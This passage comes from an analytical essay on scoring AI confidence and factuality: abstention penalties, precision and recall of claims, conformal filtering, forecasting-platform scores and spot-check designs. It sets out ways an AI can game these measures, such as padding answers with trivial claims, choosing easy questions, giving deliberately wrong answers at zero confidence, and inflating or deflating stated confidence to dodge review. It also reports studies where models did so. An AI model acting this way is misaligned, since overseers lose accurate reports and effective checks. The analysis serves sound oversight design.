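| Selective accuracy, price 0.33 | 0.623 | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.760 |
| Coverage × (selective accuracy − 0.75) | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.010 |

Raising the penalty for not answering from 0.30 to 0.33 changes the best policy from answering 40 questions to answering all of them. The penalty is hard to set because an answer's effect on an average depends on the other answers.

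Dividing by a fixed total avoids this. Moon writes the gain over always abstaining as coverage times the difference between selective accuracy and the threshold t. Each answer then contributes (p − t) divided by the number of questions, whatever else the AI answers, which is the threshold rule on a different scale.

All of these repairs assume that only the overseer chooses the questions. An AI that can add questions can meet a coverage requirement by adding trivial ones. Under the 10% cap, if it added 50 questions it was certain to get right, it could answer 35 of the questions on which its confidence is 0.7, up from ten. Under the fixed-threshold score, every trivial question it adds raises its score.

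### Precision and recall in long answers

When a model writes a biography or explains a disease, it chooses how many factual claims to make, so there is no fixed number of questions to divide by. Evaluators usually have a language model split the answer into short, self-contained claims, then check each one against retrieved documents. *Factual precision* is the share of these claims that the documents support. It is selective accuracy applied to claims, so an answer that makes only one safe claim can score 100%.

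*Factual recall* is the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain. To measure it, someone has to decide what the answer should contain. One shortcut is to set an expected number K of true claims. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, define recall as S/K, up to a maximum of 1, where S is the number of supported claims. They combine precision P and recall R into a score called F1:

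F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

If full recall requires K = 20 true claims, an answer consisting of one true claim has perfect precision but a recall of 0.05, which gives an F1 of 0.095. An answer with 20 claims, 16 of them true, has an F1 of 0.8. This removes the reward for saying almost nothing, but any true claim counts towards K, so the model can reach 20 with trivial ones.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the right number of facts depends on the question and the detail the user wants, so nobody can infer it from what models usually write. They instead build a list of facts from retrieved documents and have a language model rate each fact for relevance to the question and importance to the topic. Weighted recall is the total weight of the listed facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of the list. Adding facts that are not on the list does not raise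 weighted recall.

They tested six models, most of them small, and concluded that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33% and a recall of 7%. But on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made about eight claims for every fact on the list.

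### Shorter, vaguer and less relevant answers

Training a model for factual accuracy can lead it to make fewer claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave two small models a reward of 1 for a long answer if reference material supported every claim in it, and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward if the answer contained little information. On LongFact, the average number of claims per answer still fell from 23.3 to 15.9 for MiMo-7B, and from 22.6 to between 11.2 and 14.7 for Qwen3-4B, depending on the training version. The share of claims that were correct rose from 85% to about 91% for MiMo-7B and from 90% to 96–97% for Qwen3-4B.

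Multiplying the two figures shows that Qwen3-4B, in its shortest version, went from about 20 true claims per answer to 11, and from 2.3 false claims to 0.4. It lost about five true claims for every false one it avoided.

This is unsurprising because the reward is all-or-nothing. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, 20 claims are all true only 36% of the time, for an average reward of 0.36. A single claim averages 0.95, or 0.75 after the full deduction for giving little information, which is about twice as much. At 99% per claim, the 20-claim answer would average slightly more than the single claim, 0.82 compared with 0.79.

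Refusing to answer also scored well, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer with no claims as correct. After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of requests for biographies. These refusals probably account for much of the rise in the share of its biographies counted as fully correct, from 5% to 44%.

They tried two other ways to keep answers informative. Rewarding the model when a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's did not lengthen answers, perhaps because the original answers had so many errors that the judge rated the new model's short answers higher. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original answer lengthened answers but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

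Training can shorten answers while keeping most of their true claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 unless a checking model found a contradiction between the answer and retrieved documents. Claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. These results may differ from the LongFact results partly because fewer than a third of the original claims in these biographies were true, which left many more false claims to cut. Wang and colleagues' biographies give this explanation only weak support, since true claims per answer fell in three of their four trained versions and rose in the fourth.

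But when Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, the model earned its reward by giving very short, uninformative answers.

Rewarding precision can also encourage a model to say more. If 30 of 40 claims are true, adding ten obvious truths raises precision from 75% to 80%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of padding in an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

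Their reward for a correctly formatted answer has three terms:

F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B.

F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The added 1 also affects incentives, because an answer with one claim, if supported, scores only 0.5 on this term, while an answer with 30 claims, all supported, scores 0.97. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and quality. The table gives averages over six sets of questions for models trained from Llama-3.1-8B.

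| Reward terms | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision alone gave more true claims than the original, but a judge preferred the original's answers. Adding a reward for detail raised the scores for both precision and detail, but made the answers less relevant to the question. The win rate rose above 50% only with a reward for relevance, and it fell below 50% again when detail was weighted heavily. GPT-4o judged the final comparison and a different, smaller model judged the answers during training, so the improvement was not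 confined to the judge used in training.

The answers did get shorter at an earlier stage of the same project. Before reinforcement learning, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the model to imitate whichever of ten sampled answers had the highest precision, which cut the number of true claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared for each question before training, a reward for general quality, and a penalty for excessive length. Because the checklist is prepared in advance, the model being trained does not choose which facts are relevant.

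Vagueness is another way to avoid errors. The claim that someone was born in England is at least as likely to be true as the claim that they were born in London, so a reward for truth alone never favours the more specific claim. In the comparison by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a model rewarded for its share of supported claims tended to write superficial generalities. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the all-or-nothing reward, the win rate was 53.9%.

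To put a price on vagueness, an overseer has to measure how much a claim says. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, do this by counting how many things of the same kind a claim could describe:

I = 1 − log(number that fit the claim)/log(number of that kind).

The public database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The claim "born in London" therefore carries 0.39 units of information, and "born in England" carries 0.28. "Is a person" carries none, so trivial claims do not count towards coverage.

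Goren and colleagues used this measure to evaluate a method that replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones instead of deleting them. They measured coverage as the share of information kept. Compared with deletion, the method reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. The largest improvement, 36%, was for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Human and language-model judges generally preferred the revised answers to the originals. A vaguer claim can therefore be the right response to uncertainty, as long as the model doesn't also make claims vague when it could give the details correctly.

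Declining the whole answer wastes far more. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to abstain, its average F1 fell from 65.6 to 30.2. They then trained the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable steps, which raised F1 to 69.1, or 70.6 with further training. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) similarly trains a model on answers stripped of only as much doubtful material as each accuracy target requires. When asked for complete accuracy, the model gave answers containing only verified facts 23.6% of the time, while the comparison methods never did.

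### Deleting claims until an error bound holds

Instead of retraining a model, an overseer can remove doubtful claims from its finished answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses cases with known outcomes to control the error rate on new ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect answers to n calibration questions, split them into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and have people mark which claims are true.
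2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true, and stay true at every higher cut-off.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, sort the n cut-offs from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Delete every claim that scores below this cut-off from each new answer.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the overseer uses the 90th cut-off. If a new question comes from the same source as the others, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. The chosen cut-off therefore has a 90% chance of being high enough, in which case the shortened answer contains no false claims.

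This guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random, because the method can keep deleting claims, and an empty answer contains no false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the output may be "uninformative or even empty". Better scores let the method keep more claims. They scored each claim by generating five more answers to the question and counting how many repeated it. In GPT-4's biographies, deleting about half the claims raised the share of answers without errors from about 25% to about 80%. On mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

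*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that researchers judge usefulness separately, by how many claims the method retains. This measure has the same weakness as any coverage requirement, since an answer full of obvious statements will score well by retaining most of them.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data. An overseer who promises 90% overall may deliver much less on obscure topics.

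They also found that a 90% guarantee on medical questions left only 24% of the claims on average, or 39% with better confidence scores. They propose varying the level of the guarantee instead. For a question about shingles vaccination, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, but a 63% guarantee preserved almost all of it. The user then gets a useful answer with a lower stated chance of being error-free, and the method calibrates that chance to match the actual frequency across groups of similar questions.

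Some methods bound the average share of false claims instead of the chance of any error. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, sets this share to zero when no claims remain. If the bound is 10% and the method removes every claim from half the answers, the other half could average 20% false claims without breaking the bound. Someone who reads only the answers that still contain claims could then see twice the advertised error rate.

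In tests where models answered from retrieved documents, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that strict factuality levels often produced vacuous answers. The factuality guarantee also failed when the questions differed from the calibration data or when distracting material was present. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) keeps answers more useful by sampling whole answers that meet a confidence threshold instead of deleting claims afterwards. The improvement is largest when claims depend on one another, as in an argument that makes no sense with a step missing.

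Training can also make a model's answers differ from the calibration data. If a developer rewards the model for getting more claims past the filter, its answers change, and the guarantee from a cut-off calibrated on the old answers doesn't apply to the new ones. People would have to mark a new set of answers after each round of training.

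## Choosing what to make claims about

When someone else sets the questions, an AI can only answer them or decline. An AI that chooses its own claims, such as a research agent deciding which findings to report, can also raise its score by choosing claims that are easy to get right. A proper scoring rule encourages this even if the overseer checks every claim.

### Easy claims score best

An honest forecaster who gives a claim probability p has an expected Brier score of 1 − p(1 − p), which rises from 0.75 for a coin toss to 0.99 when p is 0.99. Honest reporting maximizes the expected score on each claim, but a forecaster who can choose among claims will prefer the ones it is nearly certain about. An AI rewarded for its average score does better by reporting that a program compiles than by estimating whether the program has a security flaw. If its forecasts also guide a decision, it may steer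 the decision towards outcomes it can predict.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, worked out which questions a forecaster should skip to get the best score. They studied websites such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, where people choose which public events to forecast. In its penalty form, the Brier score is (y − r)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster with an average penalty of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, even if she knows that probability exactly, because her expected penalty is above 0.09. If she reports anything between 0.3 and 0.7, her average will get worse whatever happens, because even the better outcome gives a penalty above 0.3² = 0.09.

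Rewarding the AI's total score instead of its average changes the incentive but doesn't remove it. As with abstention, the result depends on the form of the score. A score that adds points for accuracy encourages the AI to make as many claims as it can, however trivial, while one that only subtracts points for errors encourages it to make only claims it is sure of.

An AI that skips hard questions also skips the ones where skill affects the score most. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who reports only these base rates has an average penalty of 0.149. Answering all the rare-event questions perfectly would lower that average to 0.125, while cutting the penalty on the coin-toss questions from 0.25 to 0.15 would instead lower it to about 0.1.

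### Deliberately wrong answers

A model that answers a question and states its confidence is also choosing a claim, that its answer is correct. If the model is rewarded only for the Brier score of that confidence, it can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model they had already trained for accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. They then trained it further on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score.

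The remedy is to give an extra point for a correct answer. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected score is then p² plus a constant. This score rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be right.

They also prove which scoring rules allow this. Let λ be the bonus for a correct answer, and let S(r,1) and S(r,0) be the penalties for reporting r when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The expected reward for an honest report is

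W(p) = λp − p·S(p,1) − (1 − p)·S(p,0).

Under a proper rule, a tiny change in the report away from p has no effect on the expected penalty, so the slope of W is simply λ − [S(p,1) − S(p,0)]. The model prefers likelier answers at every level of belief if this slope is never negative, which requires

S(p,1) − S(p,0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. For the log score, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

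With the log score and a bonus of one point, W starts at 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, falls to −0.31 at p = 0.27, and returns to 0 at about p = 0.65. In the running example, the AI would deliberately give wrong answers to the 20 questions on which its belief is 0.5. An overseer who wants to keep the log score can restrict reports to between 0.01 and 0.99. The left side then never exceeds ln 99, so a bonus of 4.6 points is enough.

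Damani and colleagues saw this failure in a toy task but not in a realistic one. In the toy task, a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to guess the next. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the log score gave the invalid answer almost every time, while the model trained with the Brier score guessed right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, the realistic task, the log score did not cause a collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score. The toy task encouraged this failure more because its prompt explicitly offered the invalid answer and the model could seldom be 65% sure of any option.

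The combined reward made models much better at stating their confidence, with little loss of accuracy. The table compares the combined reward with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, combined reward | Calibration error, correctness reward | Calibration error, combined reward |
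|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The improvement on HotpotQA was also smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error fell from 0.36 to 0.23. Damani and colleagues also tried using the Brier score to train only the text after the answer, so that the score could not influence the answer itself. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

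The bonus is meant for cases where someone else chooses the question and the overseer checks every answer. If the AI can choose its questions, the bonus makes easy ones more attractive. By switching from a question where its belief is 0.5 to one where its belief is 0.95, the AI gains 0.20 points under the Brier score alone and 0.65 points with the bonus.

### Scores relative to the crowd

Forecasting platforms commonly correct for easy questions by comparing forecasters with others who answered the same question. Suppose the crowd's forecast is c, and a forecaster's score is the crowd's Brier penalty minus her own. If she believes p and reports it, her expected score is (p − c)².

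| Question | Belief p | Crowd's forecast c | Expected Brier score | Expected gain over the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, crowd right | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Easy, crowd slightly wrong | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Hard, crowd right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Hard, crowd wrong | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.09 |

Easy questions lose their advantage, but forecasters now have an incentive to look for questions on which the crowd is wrong. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* notes that this is not necessarily a problem. An overseer who already has the crowd's forecast may want its errors corrected. The incentive is a problem if the overseer wants a forecast on a particular question or wants to know how good a forecaster is in general.

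Forecasters still have a reason to stay silent if the platform ranks them by average gain. A forecaster who is certain that an event won't happen, when the crowd gives it a 5% chance, gains only 0.0025 by reporting this. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters average gains of about 0.05 or more, so a good forecaster would lower her average by sharing what she knows.

Adding up the gains instead of averaging them solves this, because even a small gain raises the total. But some platforms compare each forecaster with the average penalty of the other forecasters, rather than with the penalty of their average forecast. Copying the average forecast then never loses and usually gains. Suppose two people report 0.2 and 0.8. Their penalties average 0.34 whatever the outcome, while the penalty for reporting their average, 0.5, is 0.25. Someone who knows nothing about the question can gain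 0.09 by copying the average. This gain always equals the variance of the others' forecasts, so it is largest on the questions where they disagree most.

A forecaster who is scored relative to others can also raise her score by making theirs worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe how she could use puppet accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. She also has a reason to withhold useful information, which they suggest may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open have blank comments.

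Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts a public dispute about incentives of this kind at Metaculus. Two critics of the site's points system agreed that the scoring rule was proper, but objected that the system gave forecasters the wrong incentives about whether to predict and how much effort to put in. On many questions, a forecaster gained points even if she was as wrong as possible, so random guesses on a thousand questions could earn more than an hour's research on one. Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions. The blog post adds that anyone spamming the site for points does best by repeating the crowd's forecast, which leaves that forecast unchanged. Sempere and Lawsen see a drawback in this too, since many copied forecasts make the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news.

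In late 2023, Metaculus replaced its points with two scores. One compares forecasters with chance, and the other, the Peer score, compares them with each other. The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus first tried ranking people by their average Peer score, but the winners were lucky forecasters who had answered fewer than five questions. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus settled on averaging over at least 40 questions, counting any missing ones as zero.

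This removes the reward for a short lucky streak, but forecasters can still gain by being selective. Someone who averages +20 over 40 questions lowers her average by answering another on which she expects +10. In tournaments, Metaculus adds up Peer scores and gives zero for a skipped question, according to its *Scores FAQ*, so it is worth answering any question with a positive expected score. To discourage copying, the site hides the crowd's forecast on many tournament questions for an initial period.

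### Difficulty adjustments in AI benchmarks

Researchers who compare AI forecasters have a similar problem when the forecasters answered different questions, even if none chose which to answer. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, who answered a single set of questions in July 2024. GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, answered none of the questions the superforecasters did.

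ForecastBench adjusts each Brier penalty for the difficulty of the question, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For about half the questions, which come from prediction markets and similar platforms, the difficulty is the penalty that the market's forecast received. For the rest, which come from datasets such as economic statistics, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty together with each forecaster's skill. The adjusted penalty is the raw penalty minus the question's difficulty, plus a constant. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the adjustment does not affect whether a score is proper. A forecaster can't make a question count as harder by changing her report, at least when many others have answered it.

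Other researchers measure a question's difficulty from the forecasters' own penalties. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average penalty on each question, and *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) also divides by the spread of the penalties.

Subtracting difficulty assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this on 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench and found that the advantage varied. Forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, and worst when it was near 0 or 100%. The gap between the two was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' overall margin of 0.017 over the market. Among the 90 strongest entries, the gap was only 0.013. Correcting for it barely changed the superforecasters' result, because their mix of questions happened not to favour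 them.

A forecaster who can choose questions freely could exploit this gap by picking those on which the market is least certain, whereas the raw Brier score encourages the opposite. ForecastBench limits that choice by requiring models to answer at least 95% of the questions and entering a forecast of 50% for any they skip.

Copying is harder to prevent because the main competition shows entrants a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and these prices. Copying would have improved most entries. Of the 527 Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

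In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It cautioned that the comparison extrapolates from the 2024 forecasts and becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had made a similar criticism in April, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result. The institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

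### Choosing when to speak

Forecasters often choose when to make a claim as well as what to claim, and a score that weights time badly can reward them for lying. Sempere and Lawsen found this problem on Good Judgment Open and related sites, which average a forecaster's penalty over the time a question is open. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise closes after a year with the answer no. Her forecast during those two weeks makes up her whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. She minimises her expected penalty by reporting 74% during those weeks instead of 10%. Metaculus avoids this by fixing the weight of each day in advance, so that the days after an early resolution still count, with a score of zero.

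Even when the score handles time correctly, a free choice of timing can make an ignorant predictor look skilled. In *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, Qiao and Valiant (2019) consider a sequence of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as a record of whether a share price rose each day. The predictor sees the numbers one at a time and must make exactly one prediction, of the average of the next m numbers. It chooses both m and when to predict. Qiao and Valiant assume nothing about how the numbers arise. An opponent may even choose them to cause errors, but must fix the whole sequence in advance.

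The predictor can still do well on every sequence. If n = 2ᵏ, the following method, which Andrew Drucker published in 2013, has an expected squared error of at most 1/k:

1. Draw a whole number j between 1 and k at random, and divide the sequence into blocks of length 2ʲ.
2. Pick one of these blocks at random and observe its first half.
3. Predict that the second half will have the same average as the first.

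The method works because no sequence can be unpredictable at every timescale. Coin tosses are unpredictable one at a time, but the average of a thousand tosses is almost always close to one half. A sequence that alternates between long runs of zeros and long runs of ones is unpredictable over long windows, but its next few values are usually the same as its last few.

The proof makes this precise. If a block has average μ and its two halves have averages μ₁ and μ₂, then

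μ(1 − μ) = ½[μ₁(1 − μ₁) + μ₂(1 − μ₂)] + ¼(μ₁ − μ₂)².

The last term is a quarter of the squared error the predictor makes on that block. Halving all the blocks therefore lowers the average of μ(1 − μ) by a quarter of the average squared error at that length. The average of μ(1 − μ) starts at no more than ¼ and can't fall below zero, so the average squared errors at the k lengths add up to at most 1. A predictor that picks one of the k lengths at random therefore has an expected squared error of at most 1/k.

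This bound falls slowly as the sequence gets longer. It is 0.1 for 1,024 numbers and 0.05 for about a million, and reaching 0.01 takes 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. By comparison, always predicting 0.5 guarantees a squared error of at most 0.25. Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

They also prove that the predictor needs this freedom. If it always predicts at the same moment, always uses the same window length, or must predict the average of everything that remains, some sequence gives it an expected squared error of at least 1/64, however large n is. *Exponential Weights Algorithms for Selective Learning* (2021) finds a similar limit in a related problem, where the learner chooses a model to fit the upcoming data. There, the error never shrinks to zero if the window length is restricted to a narrow range. An overseer can therefore remove the ignorant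 predictor's guarantee by setting the moment or the window length herself.

### Passing a test without knowledge

An overseer who sets the questions and the timing may still fail to detect ignorance. Suppose a forecaster must state a probability of rain every day, and the overseer decides in advance how to test the record. A common test is calibration, which requires rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for other forecasts.

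Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this calibration test in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes, as *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) recounts. The forecaster must choose forecasts at random, because any rule without randomness fails on the sequence in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The weather may depend on past forecasts, but not on the same day's random draw. In 2001, Ehud Lehrer extended the result to stricter tests, which check calibration separately on several subsequences of days.

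Alvaro Sandroni's 2003 theorem extends beyond calibration to any test that uses a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, provided that an expert who reports the true probabilities is likely to pass it, whatever process generates the outcomes. For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can randomize their forecasts in a way that is also likely to pass, whatever the outcomes.

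The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster knew the probabilities the opponent was using, she could report them and probably pass. The minimax theorem then implies that she has a single randomized strategy that does as well against every opponent, even if she doesn't know the probabilities.

Qiao and Valiant's predictor achieves a small error by choosing what to predict. A forecaster who manipulates a test can't choose what to predict, and her forecasts may be of little use. If it rains every second day, a forecast of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of only 0.75, while someone who knows the pattern scores 1. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone was also perfectly calibrated, although every answer it gave was wrong. The Brier score distinguishes between the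 two rain forecasters because they forecast the same days. An overseer who has only one forecaster can't tell whether a score of 0.75 reflects ignorance or unpredictable weather.

An overseer can get around these results by knowing more about the process or asking more of the forecaster. In *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) require the test to accept the truth only when the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated draws from an urn of unknown composition. Under that assumption, they construct a test that accepts correct forecasts and that an ignorant forecaster can't manipulate. *A nonmanipulable test* still covers every possible process but requires the forecaster's whole theory, including what it would have predicted after events that never happened.

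The overseer can also test several forecasters together. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart that checks how often it rains for each combination of forecasts. If one forecaster always says 50% while another correctly alternates between 0% and 100%, it never rains on days when they forecast 50% and 0%, so the first forecaster fails. Feinberg and Stewart prove that when one of the forecasters is informed, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only under a small set of processes, in a technical sense of "small". The guarantee does not apply if no forecaster in the group is informed.

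## When the report decides whether it is checked

An overseer who can check only some answers will want to check the ones the AI doubts. In the running example, the AI expects to get 24 of its 100 answers wrong, including ten of the 20 that it believes have a 0.5 chance of being right. On average, ten checks on randomly drawn answers would find 2.4 errors, while ten checks on answers reported at 0.5 would find five. But the chance of a check then depends on the confidence the AI reports, so the AI can avoid a check by reporting a higher number.

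### A cut-off for review

Suppose the overseer checks every claim reported below 0.9 and awards its Brier score, but gives every other claim full credit of 1 point. An AI with a belief of 0.7 expects 0.79 points from an honest report and gets 1 for certain by reporting 0.9. Any belief strictly between 0 and 0.9 creates the same incentive. An honest AI would send 60 of the 100 answers to review, leaving about two errors among the 40 unchecked answers. An AI that follows its incentive would send none, leaving all 24 errors unchecked.

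Making the credit less generous doesn't solve the problem. The overseer could give each unchecked claim the score an honest forecaster would expect at that confidence, 1 − r(1 − r), which is 0.91 for a report of 0.9. The AI with a belief of 0.7 still gains by reporting 0.9, because it would get only 0.79 for reporting 0.7. It gains even more by reporting 1, which receives a full point.

A constant default payment above the cut-off also fails. If the payment is 0.91, an AI with any belief between 0.1 and 0.9 still gains by inflating its report. If it is 0.75, inflating no longer helps, but an AI with a belief of 0.95 now gains by reporting below the cut-off. It expects about 0.949 from the check if it reports 0.89, compared with 0.75 if it reports honestly.

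Replacing the cut-off with a gradual rule does not help either. Suppose the overseer checks a report of r with probability 1 − 0.9r and gives unchecked claims a constant default score d. With d at 0.75, an AI with a belief of 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.66, because it expects to beat the default when checked and so gains from more checks. With d at 0.85, it does best by reporting 1. A slight misreport barely worsens the expected Brier score, but it changes the check probability in proportion to its size. The AI therefore gains by misreporting unless the check probability is flat around the honest report or its expected score exactly equals the default.

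Language models respond to cut-offs. Zhou and colleagues offered models a benefit for being among the most confident agents in a group. Stated confidence rose by 0.218, and 95.8% of the agents that could cross the cut-off by exaggerating did so. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. An agent whose belief is close enough to the cut-off gains by crossing it, however heavily the score counts.

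An AI can also avoid a check by reporting low confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who decides whether to delegate a task based on an AI's stated confidence. She sees how well the AI performs only if she delegates, so an AI that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence, though it then loses its fee. The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in a two-period version of this game. If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a confident report, so the AI could bluff without damaging its reputation. A language model that knew its true chance of success claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

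### Checks the report cannot influence

Random checks avoid these problems. Suppose the overseer fixes the check probability q and the default payment d before the AI reports. The AI's expected reward under the Brier score is then

q·[1 − p(1 − p) − (p − r)²] + (1 − q)·d.

The report r appears only in −q(p − r)², which is highest when r = p if q > 0. The same proof works for any proper score, since multiplying the score by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change which report is best. The overseer may check some topics more often than others, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the AI's report. Zhou and colleagues set their audit probabilities using only public information available before the reports.

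The expected loss from misreporting shrinks as q, the probability of a check, falls. If the overseer checks one claim in ten, an AI with a belief of 0.7 loses 0.009 on average by reporting 1, instead of the 0.09 it would lose if every claim were checked. An outside benefit of 0.01 is then enough to make the lie worthwhile.

Small flaws in the default payment matter more for the same reason. Lovén and Tarkoma show that adding a smooth payoff to a proper score makes honesty suboptimal wherever the payoff rises or falls with the report. When q is 0.1, a default payment that rises by only 0.01 as the report goes from 0 to 1 raises the AI's best report by 0.045. If the payment rises by 0.1 instead, the best report rises by 0.45. Under the Brier score, this distortion is the same for every belief until the report reaches its maximum of 1, so an overseer who knows the slope can subtract it from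 any report below 1.

### Paying unchecked claims what they report

A constant default is unacceptable in some settings. Meir and colleagues want a student whom the teacher does not retest to receive at least the grade she reported for her home exam. They also let the retest result s vary randomly around the student's competence p. For a true-or-false claim, s is 1 or 0 and p is the AI's belief that the claim is true.

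One simple scheme gives a student the quadratic score 2sr − r² if she is retested and her reported grade r otherwise. For a true-or-false claim, the quadratic score equals the Brier score if the claim is true and the Brier score minus 1 if it is false. The quadratic score is strictly proper, and honestly reporting a probability p scores p² on average. But Meir and colleagues show in an appendix that the scheme makes honesty the best policy only if the teacher retests everyone.

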